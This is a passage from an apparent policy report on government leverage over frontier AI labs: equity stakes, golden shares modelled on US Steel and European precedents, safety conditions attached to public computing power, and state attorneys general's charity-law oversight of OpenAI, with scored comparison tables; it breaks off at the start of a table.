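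Sanders would instead give the owner a public purpose. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, their goals would include public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The commission itself would then have to choose between safety and solvency whenever a delay was expensive.

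A commission that owned half of every large lab would gain little when one lab took customers from another, so, unlike a small investor, it could press all of them to slow down together. It would need an exemption from antitrust law to do this openly, and the same power could also suppress useful competition.

Warrants could give a small stake some effect on safety. A lab could issue warrants that the government may use only if the lab breaks a specified commitment, such as finishing an agreed set of tests before release. Suppose a $1 trillion lab issued such warrants for 5 percent more shares at half the current price. Breaking the commitment would transfer about $24 billion from its other shareholders to the public, so those shareholders would have good reason to watch the managers. A court or an independent panel should decide whether a breach has occurred, because the government would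 profit from finding one.

### How an equity stake scores

On its own, a small stake that the government votes with the board passes none of the five tests for benefits. It can spread some of the gains from AI, which is part of legitimacy, but it doesn't provide public consent. The ratings below compare Sanders's bill with a plan in which every frontier lab donates a 5 percent stake on the terms of the government's Intel stake.

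| Test | 5 percent, on Intel's terms | Sanders's bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fail | Fail | Owning shares does not keep out a foreign intelligence service |
| Sight | Fail | Partial | Intel's terms include no information rights; public directors could learn about unreleased models, but not at labs with low sales |
| Stopping | Fail | Fail, narrowly | A board could hold back a model, but neither plan sets out who may order a stop or on what evidence |
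| Racing | Fail | Partial | Only a large owner of every major lab could press them all to wait |
| Legitimacy | Fail | Partial | The president could accept a donation without a vote in Congress; the bill would need one, but has not survived a change of party |
| Concentration | Pass | Partial | One commission would hold great power over every large lab, with Senate confirmation as a safeguard |
| Political misuse | Fail | Partial | Officials could favor labs that gave shares; courts could hold the commission to its legal goals |
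| Talent and competition | Pass | Fail | The tax would also apply when employees receive new shares, so some would leave for smaller firms |
| Secrecy | Pass | Pass | Neither plan hides more than labs hide now |
| Provocation | Pass, narrowly | Fail | A financial holding gives Beijing little to object to, but it could cite half-ownership as state control |

If Congress put the 5 percent into an independent, non-voting fund, the marks for legitimacy and political misuse would rise to partial. The other marks would stay the same.

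## Writing a golden share

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of public ownership spread AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. A golden share can only strengthen oversight, because it gives the government a veto over specified company decisions but normally pays no dividend. The government also gains nothing when the lab's share price rises, so it avoids the financial conflict of interest that comes with an ordinary stake.

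### How one share can carry a veto

A company's charter, the founding document it files with a state, can create several classes of shares with different rights. To make a golden share, the shareholders amend the charter to add a class with a single share and to bar the company from taking certain steps without the written consent of that share's holder. The company then issues the share to the government.

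The other shareholders can't vote the clause away. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a class of shares gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its rights, and the government is the only voter in this class. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026. Even that majority could not remove a golden share. A merger might remove it, because Delaware courts have let companies eliminate a class of shares by merging into another company with a different charter. The list of decisions that need consent should therefore include mergers.

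The charter can set an end date for the share, or the holder can give it up. When Britain privatized the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, it kept a golden share that stopped any investor from owning more than 15 percent until the end of 1990. Ministers gave up that protection in 1989, and Ford bought the company.

### The share in US Steel

The US government got its first golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. President Biden had blocked this one, but President Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, and S&P Global (2025) describe the terms. The company needs consent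 to do any of the following:

- cut the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- make a significant purchase of a competing American business
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other plant before June 18, 2035, apart from temporary stoppages
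- make certain changes to its trade, labor and sourcing decisions

The government may also appoint one independent director. The share has no other votes and no end date, and the government can't transfer it. The charter makes anything the company does without the required consent "null and void ab initio" (from the beginning), as quoted in The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

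The charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but the Associated Press article *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) points out that the wording is specific to Trump. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. He appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, as the government's director.

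The first test came in September 2025, when US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City but promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and on September 19 the company reversed its decision without explaining why. The White House said it had blocked the move "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025).

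That December the company decided to restart one of the plant's blast furnaces. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City's Blast Furnace B* (2026) attributes the restart to customer demand and reports that the company hired about 400 people and the furnace was producing steel again by March 30, 2026. The threat may have kept the plant going until business recovered, or the company might have returned to the plant anyway. Because the government published no reasons, outsiders can't tell how much national security had to do with the threat.

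The veto also affects union bargaining, which it doesn't cover. The steelworkers' union began its 2026 pay talks with some protection against jobs moving overseas, which it would normally have had to bargain for, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). But the share doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears.

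### Whether the same law would reach an AI lab

The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the share is legally sound. Congress has authorized the executive branch to impose conditions on foreign takeovers, and courts can't review the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* reports that the share reminds some constitutional scholars of Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The comparison is weak, because Truman acted without statutory authority and US Steel agreed to the terms.

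However, the legal argument depends on a foreign buyer. If American investors own a lab and no foreigner is buying into it, CFIUS has no deal to approve and so can't impose conditions. The government would need to pass a new statute or offer the lab something in exchange for the share. A statute is better because it could cover every lab at once.

### Britain's defense companies and the European courts

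Britain has used golden shares for much longer, and for a narrower purpose. When the government sold its last ordinary shares in British Aerospace in 1985, it kept a special share worth £1, and it still holds one in the company's successor, BAE Systems. BAE's rules prevent any foreign investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes and require a British chief executive and a mostly British board. The company can't change those rules without the government's consent. The government holds a similar share in Rolls-Royce, which makes reactors for nuclear submarines.

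Ministers wanted private managers to run the arms industry without letting foreigners take it over. The golden share in BAE doesn't help ministers choose which weapons the company designs, but they can influence its designs as a customer.

Many other European golden shares ended up in court. European Union law generally lets investors from one member state buy companies in another, and the European Court of Justice found that government vetoes discouraged them. In 2002 it struck down France's veto over the oil company Elf Aquitaine. A government may restrict investment to protect vital interests such as energy supplies, but France had set no precise criteria for refusing consent, so investors couldn't know what it would allow. In 2003 the court rejected Britain's argument that its share in the airport operator BAA was a matter of ordinary company law. The shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce were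 easier to defend, because the EU treaties let countries protect their essential security interests in arms production.

The court did uphold Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could only object within strict time limits, had to give written reasons connected to energy supplies, and could be challenged in court. These rules are a good model for a safety share, though they don't bind an American government.

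### China's 1 percent shares

Chinese officials use small shareholdings to gain influence over internet companies. In 2021 an investor partly owned by a fund of China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. State investors have made similar deals with units of Weibo and Alibaba.

The main known use of these shares is to supervise content. According to news reports, the state's directors have a say over what appears on the companies' news and video apps. The shares can also help a company get the licenses it needs to publish such material. ByteDance says its deal was a licensing requirement in China and has no effect on TikTok abroad. Few individual vetoes have become public. The regulator could already order a company to remove a post, so a board seat mainly lets it influence content earlier and more quietly.

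### R Street's historical case

R Street uses three historical cases to argue that even a small government stake becomes a means of political control. It calls OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake a golden share, but both the proposal and the historical cases involve ordinary equity.

The German government kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it in 1996. R Street blames that stake for the company's defense of its old copper network and for Germany's slow broadband, and it contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But Norway's government owned most of Telenor, and Sweden's government was the largest shareholder in Telia, so state ownership can't be the whole explanation.

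After the Airbus A380 fell more than two years behind schedule, the leaders of France and Germany negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. This is good evidence that government owners interfere, but a golden share that covered only foreign control would have given the two governments no formal say over factories. R Street also accepts that Airbus became a serious rival to Boeing.

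France's use of its stake in Renault is the closest example to a veto. In 2015 the government spent about $1.3 billion to raise that stake from 15 to almost 20 percent so that it could block a resolution to keep one vote per share. It was using its votes to protect its own influence. A golden share gives a government similar blocking power for free, so it would have even less reason to refrain from using that power the same way.

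US Steel is R Street's only example of an actual golden share, and it supports the worry that officials will use a veto to protect jobs in politically important places. R Street also warns that a government with power over an AI company could influence what its models tell people. The Chinese shares are better evidence of that risk than any of the European cases. A safety share should therefore carry no board seat and no say over a model's political content.

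### A draft safety golden share

A share written for an AI lab could cover four decisions.

| Decision | Draft clause | Does a veto work? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights abroad | The lab may not send or store a frontier model's weights outside the United States without consent | Yes for planned moves, such as a foreign data center, but not for theft |
| Selling the company | The lab may not merge, sell its main AI assets or let a new owner gain control without consent | Yes |
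| Removing the safety committee | The lab may not abolish the committee, dismiss its members without good cause or cut its budget by more than a tenth without consent | Partly, because managers can keep the committee and ignore it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | The lab may not release a model above a stated danger threshold without consent | Partly, because the veto depends on the tests and doesn't cover use inside the lab |

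A veto works best on a sale, because lawyers have to draw up documents, the board has to vote, and a court can undo the deal if the company ignores the clause. Declaring a foreign transfer or public release of weights "null and void" is less useful, because the copies will still exist. For transfers and releases, the clause should require 30 days' notice so that the government can get a court order before the lab acts.

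The release clause also needs a threshold that someone can measure. Suppose the limit is a 20 percent success rate when untrained volunteers use the model to plan one step in making a weapon. If 9 of 50 volunteers succeed, the measured rate is 18 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 31 percent. The lab should need consent to release the model unless independent tests show that it is unlikely to be over the limit.

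A golden share would partly duplicate existing powers. CFIUS can already block a sale to a foreign buyer, and export controls can restrict model weights. A statutory power to stop models would also cover more than the share's veto on release. The share would add most when a careless American company wants to buy a careful lab, or when a lab's managers want to get rid of its safety committee.

Much of what makes a lab dangerous is decided without a vote. Researchers choose experiments, managers move computing power from safety work to new products, and engineers let AI agents write more of the code. The charter could also require government consent for large training runs, but the share would then amount to a licensing system run through company law.

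A veto also doesn't let the government order safety work, because it applies only when the lab proposes one of the listed decisions. An official has some leverage in refusing to approve a release until the lab finishes certain tests, but that leverage disappears if the lab is content to use the model in-house. Anthropic has a private arrangement that goes further in this respect. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Directors can replace a chief executive who neglects safety.

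The share also has to be in the right company. Google could move DeepMind's researchers and weights to another subsidiary, so the clause should bind every part of the group that holds a frontier model.

### Keeping the veto from becoming political

A veto held by one official is as open to abuse as a power to stop models. A president could block a merger by a critic's lab but approve the same deal for a friend's. In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler warns that intervention in single companies is especially open to corruption, and wants Congress to define the government's powers and guarantee due process. Officials would also learn about sales before other investors did, so they would need strict rules against trading on that information.

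Even an honest holder of a golden share can make a company's future unpredictable. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* expects a permanent veto to expose US Steel's strategy to policy swings between administrations. A lab that plans data centers years ahead would have the same problem.

The Harvard Law Review article argues that this discretion is an advantage, because a company can explain its circumstances and persuade the government not to use its veto, which a fixed ban wouldn't allow. This is a fair point about a sale, which may be good or bad for safety depending on the buyer. But discretion also makes private pressure easier, so the discussions need a written record.

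The statute should give the veto to an office rather than a named person and require two signatures, such as those of the Commerce Secretary and the head of CAISI. A refusal should include written grounds that relate to one of the listed dangers. These rules would not have helped at Granite City, where a threat was enough. The log suggested for requests to delay a model should therefore also cover every contact with a lab about a decision on the list.

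The lab should be able to challenge a refusal in a federal court, which would check the facts as well as the procedure. If the government misses its 30-day deadline on a sale, its silence can count as consent. A lab that wants to publish weights should have to wait for a decision, as under licensing, but could ask the court to order one.

The share should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Any five-year period includes a presidential election, so a later government would have to defend the veto or let it expire. A lab might postpone a sale until the share expires, but Congress could prevent this by voting on renewal a year early.

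### How a golden share scores

Both versions below apply to every frontier lab and cover the four decisions in the draft. In the first, the president holds the veto personally and the agreement stays unpublished, as at US Steel. The second is a statute with the safeguards just described.

| Test | President's veto | Statute with safeguards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fail | Fail | A veto can stop a planned transfer but not a thief |
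| Sight | Fail | Fail | Officials would hear about planned releases, but not about models kept in-house |
| Stopping | Fail | Partial | Only the statute sets out the evidence for a refusal, and neither version can halt a model already in use |
| Racing | Fail | Fail | A lab that takes extra time over safety still falls behind |
| Legitimacy | Fail | Partial | Congress would vote on the statute, but it has not survived a change of party |
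| Concentration | Fail | Pass | One person could decide who owns every lab; the statute splits that power and could keep rival labs from merging |
| Political misuse | Fail | Partial | Courts could review refusals under the statute, though some private pressure would escape the log |
| Talent and competition | Fail, narrowly | Partial | Investors may avoid small labs that they can't freely sell, though a court could enforce the deadlines |
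| Secrecy | Fail | Pass | The statute requires a log and written grounds |
| Provocation | Fail, narrowly | Pass, narrowly | A president's personal veto looks like state control; a civilian one resembles shares that Beijing already holds |

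## Attaching conditions to publicly supported computing power

A government that supplies something a lab needs, such as computing power, can ask for commitments in return, whereas a golden share only lets it block what the lab proposes. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so a contract may be the quickest way to make a lab's promise to test its models or admit evaluators legally binding.

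### Why computing power gives a state leverage

A frontier lab needs chips, electricity, land for its data centers and permits to build them. All of these are scarce, and a large data center is hard to hide. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 makers of each product on the international list of controlled nuclear goods. On the same estimate, the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much electricity as a city of a million people.

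A government could use that scarcity to compel labs. Belfield suggests letting a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if it accepts oversight. The Defense Production Act, an American law for directing industry in the national interest, grants broader powers as written. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president might use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether that would work without Congress or the courts.

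Conditional support is milder because the lab can turn it down. It also has legal limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for federal money, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded program. A requirement to test models that a lab trains on public machines is much easier to defend than a condition on what its chatbot may say.

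### What governments offer now

The largest American offer is federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A year later it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion complex at Paducah, a former uranium plant, with its own gas power station, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The department's nuclear weapons agency announced that Amentum, a contractor, would negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The plan includes 2 gigawatts of on-site power generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

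A lease binds the developer, and developers such as Brookfield and Amentum don't train frontier models. A safety condition therefore binds a lab only if the lease requires the developer to include it in its own contract with the lab. Defense contracts routinely pass duties down to subcontractors this way. The Department of Energy can also change its plans for a site. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge.

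The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, offers computing power and data. The Energy Department leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the mission produced 297 projects in its first year.

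The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Department of Energy to vet users, hold outside partners to strict cybersecurity standards, and settle who owns the resulting inventions. It doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The department is also poorly placed to demand such tests, because companies are helping to pay for the mission. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

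The first new machine for Genesis is Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with just over 4,000 AI chips. AMD, which makes the chips, is investing in it alongside the department. OLCF, the laboratory's computing center, operates Lux and reserves half of its time for Genesis. The other half is for AMD and paying partners. Each partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months (a node is a group of eight chips), so that half has room for at most five partners. Lux has the same security controls as Oak Ridge's existing flagship machine.

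A second AMD machine, Discovery, should be ready in 2029. Under both deals, the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the equipment and capital, and the two sides share the computing time, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*.

The Department of Energy is planning a much bigger system, Solstice, with Nvidia, Oracle and Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a smaller companion, Equinox, will have 10,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The department describes the arrangement as a model of shared investment and shared computing power. But Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be built.

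The National AI Research Resource serves researchers and teachers rather than frontier labs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot in 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs are therefore donors, and the government has nothing to withhold from them. The NSF also paid for Horizon, an academic supercomputer at the University of Texas that opened to its first users in November 2026 (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*).

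The European Union aims its offer more directly at companies. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Private investors would pay most of the cost, and the public partners would get computing time for their share. The EU has less reason to put safety clauses in these contracts, because its AI Act covers powerful models sold in Europe no matter whose machines trained them. It could still use the contracts to require protection against foreign states, which the Act's code of practice largely leaves to companies.

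| Support | Who owns or pays | Who operates | Who gets access | Safety or security condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah and Savannah River | Government owns the land; private investors fund the buildings | Brookfield at Paducah; Amentum is negotiating at Savannah River | The developers' customers | Depends on the lease; Savannah River's was still to be negotiated in July 2026 |
| Lux | Energy Department and AMD | Oak Ridge | Genesis projects, AMD, paying partners | Federal security controls and user vetting |
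| Solstice | Shared, but the split is unclear | Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle | Government scientists and the companies | Genesis rules would cover its work for the mission |
| National AI Research Resource | Federal agencies and company donors | Each provider | Approved researchers and teachers | Each provider's terms of use |
| EU gigafactories | Mostly private investors, with EU and national money | Private-public consortia | Companies, researchers, public bodies | The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU |

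These programs protect the machines and the data on them. In the United States, none of them yet makes a frontier lab handle its own models more safely.

### Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories

The US national laboratories have a longer record of combining public ownership with private management. During the Second World War the government built Los Alamos and had the University of California run it. Contractors now operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit research organization Battelle, manages Oak Ridge.

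The government owns the land, buildings and major equipment. It sets the laboratory's mission and budget, writes the safety and security rules, and keeps officials on site. The contractor employs the scientists and directs their daily work. The department grades the contractor each year, and the grade affects the contractor's fee and its chances of keeping the contract. If the department picks a new contractor, most of the staff usually stay and work for it.

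A contractor in this position can survive a long halt in its work. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Pete Nanos, suspended nearly all work there after a laser injured a student's eye and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Some work did not resume for months, and estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The laboratory survived because it had no customers to lose to a competitor, but a frontier lab that stopped for as long might not recover its position.

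The arrangement used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would be hard to apply to a company like OpenAI. The government can replace UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge, because the government owns the laboratory and the staff stay. If it owned only a data center, a dismissed AI company would leave with its researchers and model weights. To have the same power over a frontier lab, the government would have to own the weights and be able to move the staff to a new employer, which comes close to nationalization. The arrangement suits a narrower job, such as running a secure public cluster where several labs train or test their most dangerous systems under the Department of Energy's rules.

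### A shared cluster for the United States and its allies

Belfield proposes a much larger partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. The allies would include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The partners would pay for one cluster of the most advanced chips, located in the United States and guarded by American security agencies.

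The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of chips, since other customers have already ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners pay for a larger cluster.
4. Other national and private frontier projects join. Chipmakers give the partnership priority, and might eventually sell their best chips to no one else for a set period.
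5. The partnership provides a place to monitor arms-control agreements with rival states.

Cost is one reason for sharing, since Belfield expects a cluster for a 2030-scale training run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies also have things the United States needs, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Together, the United States and its allies would have a clear lead over China, which would give them more time for safety work. Belfield also argues that a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments and companies knew about each training run. The partners could reassure a rival by showing it redacted test results.

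On these grounds Belfield ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peace and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility.

The proposal would share less power among countries than it first appears to. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by financial contribution, but thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide and the others would advise. Their main protection would be the threat to leave.

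That threat is weak once an ally has paid for a cluster on American soil. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs and the United States has first access. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from that program for buying Russian air defenses, although Turkey had invested more than $1 billion in it. Belfield acknowledges that the program is also notorious for delays and overspending.

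The objection about concentration is more serious. By the fourth phase the partnership would be a single Western project, with the dangers that Forethought describes, and chipmakers might refuse to supply anyone who tried to compete with it, though several governments would at least be watching for abuse. China could also see the partnership as a military alliance built to keep it behind, and Belfield rules out Chinese membership as neither feasible nor desirable. Reassuring test results might help, but only if Chinese officials believed them. The second phase on its own offers a better balance of benefits and risks, because the partners would gain a well-tested model and a secure cluster while independent labs kept operating.

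### How large an offer has to be

A lab will accept a condition if the support helps it more than the condition hinders it, and if it can't get similar support elsewhere without one. Time saved or lost is a useful measure of the help and the hindrance, because labs compete on speed.

In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips and said it expected them to provide well over 1 gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Suppose a lab has 1 gigawatt and needs 90 days for a training run. If public support adds a fraction s to its capacity, the run takes 90/(1 + s) days. The table assumes that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and that the lab gets the whole amount listed.

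| Public offer | Power | Addition to the lab's capacity | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid half of Lux | 4 megawatts | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Equinox | 20 megawatts | 2% | 1.8 |
| Solstice, or one EU gigafactory | 200 megawatts | 20% | 15 |
| Savannah River data center | 1,000 megawatts | 100% | 45 |

Suppose the government asks for 30 days of independent testing before release. The lab loses no time if the support shortens its training run from 90 days to 60, which takes an extra 0.5 gigawatts. Half of Lux would shorten the run by about nine hours. All of Solstice would shorten it by only 15 days, while the Savannah River site would shorten it by more than 30.

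The calculation overstates the offer's value by assuming that machines in different places work together perfectly, and understates it by ignoring any money the lab saves. The offer loses value as the lab grows. If the lab doubled its own capacity to 2 gigawatts, the same run would take 45 days without the Savannah River site and 30 days with it. That would save 15 days, too few to make up for 30 days of testing.

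Size alone does not give the government leverage either, because leverage also depends on a lab's alternatives. At Savannah River the government contributes the land and helps with permits, but private investors have to pay for most of the rest. The government would have a great deal of leverage if every other site meant waiting two years for a connection to the electricity grid, but none if a lab could find a similar site in Texas just as soon. The Energy Department should therefore ask for safety conditions before it signs its leases, while it still has something developers want.

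### Support too small or too large

Most current support is too small to influence a frontier lab. A government that attaches demanding conditions to it will mainly burden universities and startups, which have fewer alternatives, while the largest labs carry on as before. Governments with small programs would do better to use the computing time for independent safety research and to seek authority over the labs through legislation.

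Very large-scale support creates the opposite problem, because the government comes to depend on the lab. Suppose it builds a cluster for one lab and expects $10 billion a year in rent. If the lab pays only for the time it uses, a three-month safety pause costs the Treasury $2.5 billion. Local officials would also worry about jobs. The Paducah project alone should create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Agencies whose research ran on the lab's models would also have reason to oppose a pause.

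The lab's bankruptcy would be worse. Britain agreed in 1968 to contribute £47 million to a new Rolls-Royce jet engine and offered another £42 million when costs overran, but the company still collapsed in February 1971. A Conservative government that had promised not to rescue failing firms nationalized it because the air force and many airlines depended on its engines. In AI, investors could also put pressure on the government. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and thinks no American government would want to cause a crash by stopping them from profiting from AI.

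### Writing the contract

Kalash recommends that governments rule out automatic rescues from the start and refuse supported companies any exemption from bankruptcy, competition or liability law. A promise not to rescue a company is hard to believe when the government can't do without that company, so the contract should also limit the disruption if it fails. Kalash suggests that a third party hold the lab's safety documents and essential model infrastructure, and that the lab guarantee continued service to critical public users. A public cluster should also have several tenants, with none using more than a third of it, and run on standard equipment that another lab could take over.

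The lab should owe a fixed rent whether or not it uses the machines. An official can then order a pause at no cost to the Treasury, unless the lab runs out of money. The lab will dislike this term, and it should be able to recover its rent for the pause if a court finds the order unjustified.

Safety conditions should apply to the models trained on a public cluster as well as to the use of the cluster itself. Otherwise a lab could train a model there, copy the weights to its own servers and release the model without the promised tests. A lab could also use the public cluster for harmless work, which would free its own machines for a dangerous project. To prevent that, the contract has to cover every frontier model the lab trains while the contract is in force, and the lab will want much more support in return.

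Hardware could help enforce these conditions. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Under another proposal, an auditor would send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip is busy with an unreported run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the work. Chipmakers would need time to build the signature requirement into their products. Until then, the operator of a public cluster can refuse to run a job or cut the power.

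An official could also threaten to end the support for political reasons. A lab that has moved half its work to a federal site can't leave quickly, so the contract should list the grounds for termination and require the government to give its reasons in writing. A court should be able to keep the machines running while it considers a dispute, unless the government shows an immediate danger.

### How conditional computing power scores

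The ratings compare three options: current American programs, a contract that attaches the terms just described to an offer large enough to attract most labs, and Belfield's partnership after other frontier projects have joined it. The second assumes that Congress approves the money and the main terms.

| Test | Current programs | Large conditional offer | Allied partnership | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
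| Weights | Fail | Fail today | Fail today | Contracts can require strong security, but no one has shown that it would stop a top foreign service |
| Sight | Fail | Partial | Partial | A lab can refuse the offer; allies would see inside the partnership, but Washington could cut off their access |
| Stopping | Fail | Partial | Partial | The contract binds only labs that sign; the partnership could halt a run, but Washington could overrule a halt |
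| Racing | Fail | Fail | Partial | Labs that refuse the offer can race ahead; a merged project has no Western rival, but Washington could still rush it |
| Legitimacy | Fail | Partial | Partial | Legislatures would approve the last two, but neither has survived a change of party |
| Concentration | Pass | Partial | Fail | The contract limits each tenant's share; the partnership would absorb its competitors |
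| Political misuse | Partial | Partial | Partial | Officials choose whom to support, though courts can review contracts and legislatures can withhold money |
| Talent and competition | Pass | Pass | Fail | Strict vetting and a single employer would drive some researchers out |
| Secrecy | Pass | Pass, if the contract is public | Partial | The partnership would work behind closed doors, with several legislatures as a check |
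| Provocation | Fail, narrowly | Pass, narrowly | Fail | The Genesis order compares itself to the Manhattan Project; civilian leases resemble China's own subsidies, while the partnership excludes China |

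## Using state attorneys general and charity law

State attorneys general, the chief lawyers of the US states, already have an unusual power over one frontier lab, OpenAI, because a charity controls it. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used that power to get 20 commitments from the company, several of them about safety.

### Why a state's lawyer can oversee a lab

A charity has no owners, and its directors must use its money, and any gains on it, for the purpose in its founding documents. The intended beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to sue directors who break this rule, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

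Delaware and California both have a claim to oversee OpenAI. Its nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware, and under a long-standing American rule, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, such as its directors' duties, even if its offices are elsewhere. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

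Attorneys general mostly use charity law to protect money. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state secured about $3 billion for two new health foundations. But OpenAI's charitable purpose is about the effects of a technology, so an attorney general can argue that its directors have betrayed that purpose by allowing a reckless release, even if nobody has misused any money.

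### The plan to restructure OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money and capped investors' returns. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In 2024 the press reported a plan to turn OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The plan would have ended the OpenAI nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

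Critics in a campaign called Not For Private Gain argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control, because its purpose was to steer the technology rather than earn money from it. A separate petition asked Bonta to step in. In a May 2025 letter to his office, OpenAI (2025) answered that it was meeting all its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The same month, after pressure from both states, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

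Jennings and Bonta spent the next five months negotiating the details. The final deal gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The deal also removed the caps on investors' profits. The Not For Private Gain campaign judged in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the deal still went against the charity's mission but was much better than the original plan.

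### The terms clause by clause

Delaware published its terms in a press release. California set out its terms in more detail in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
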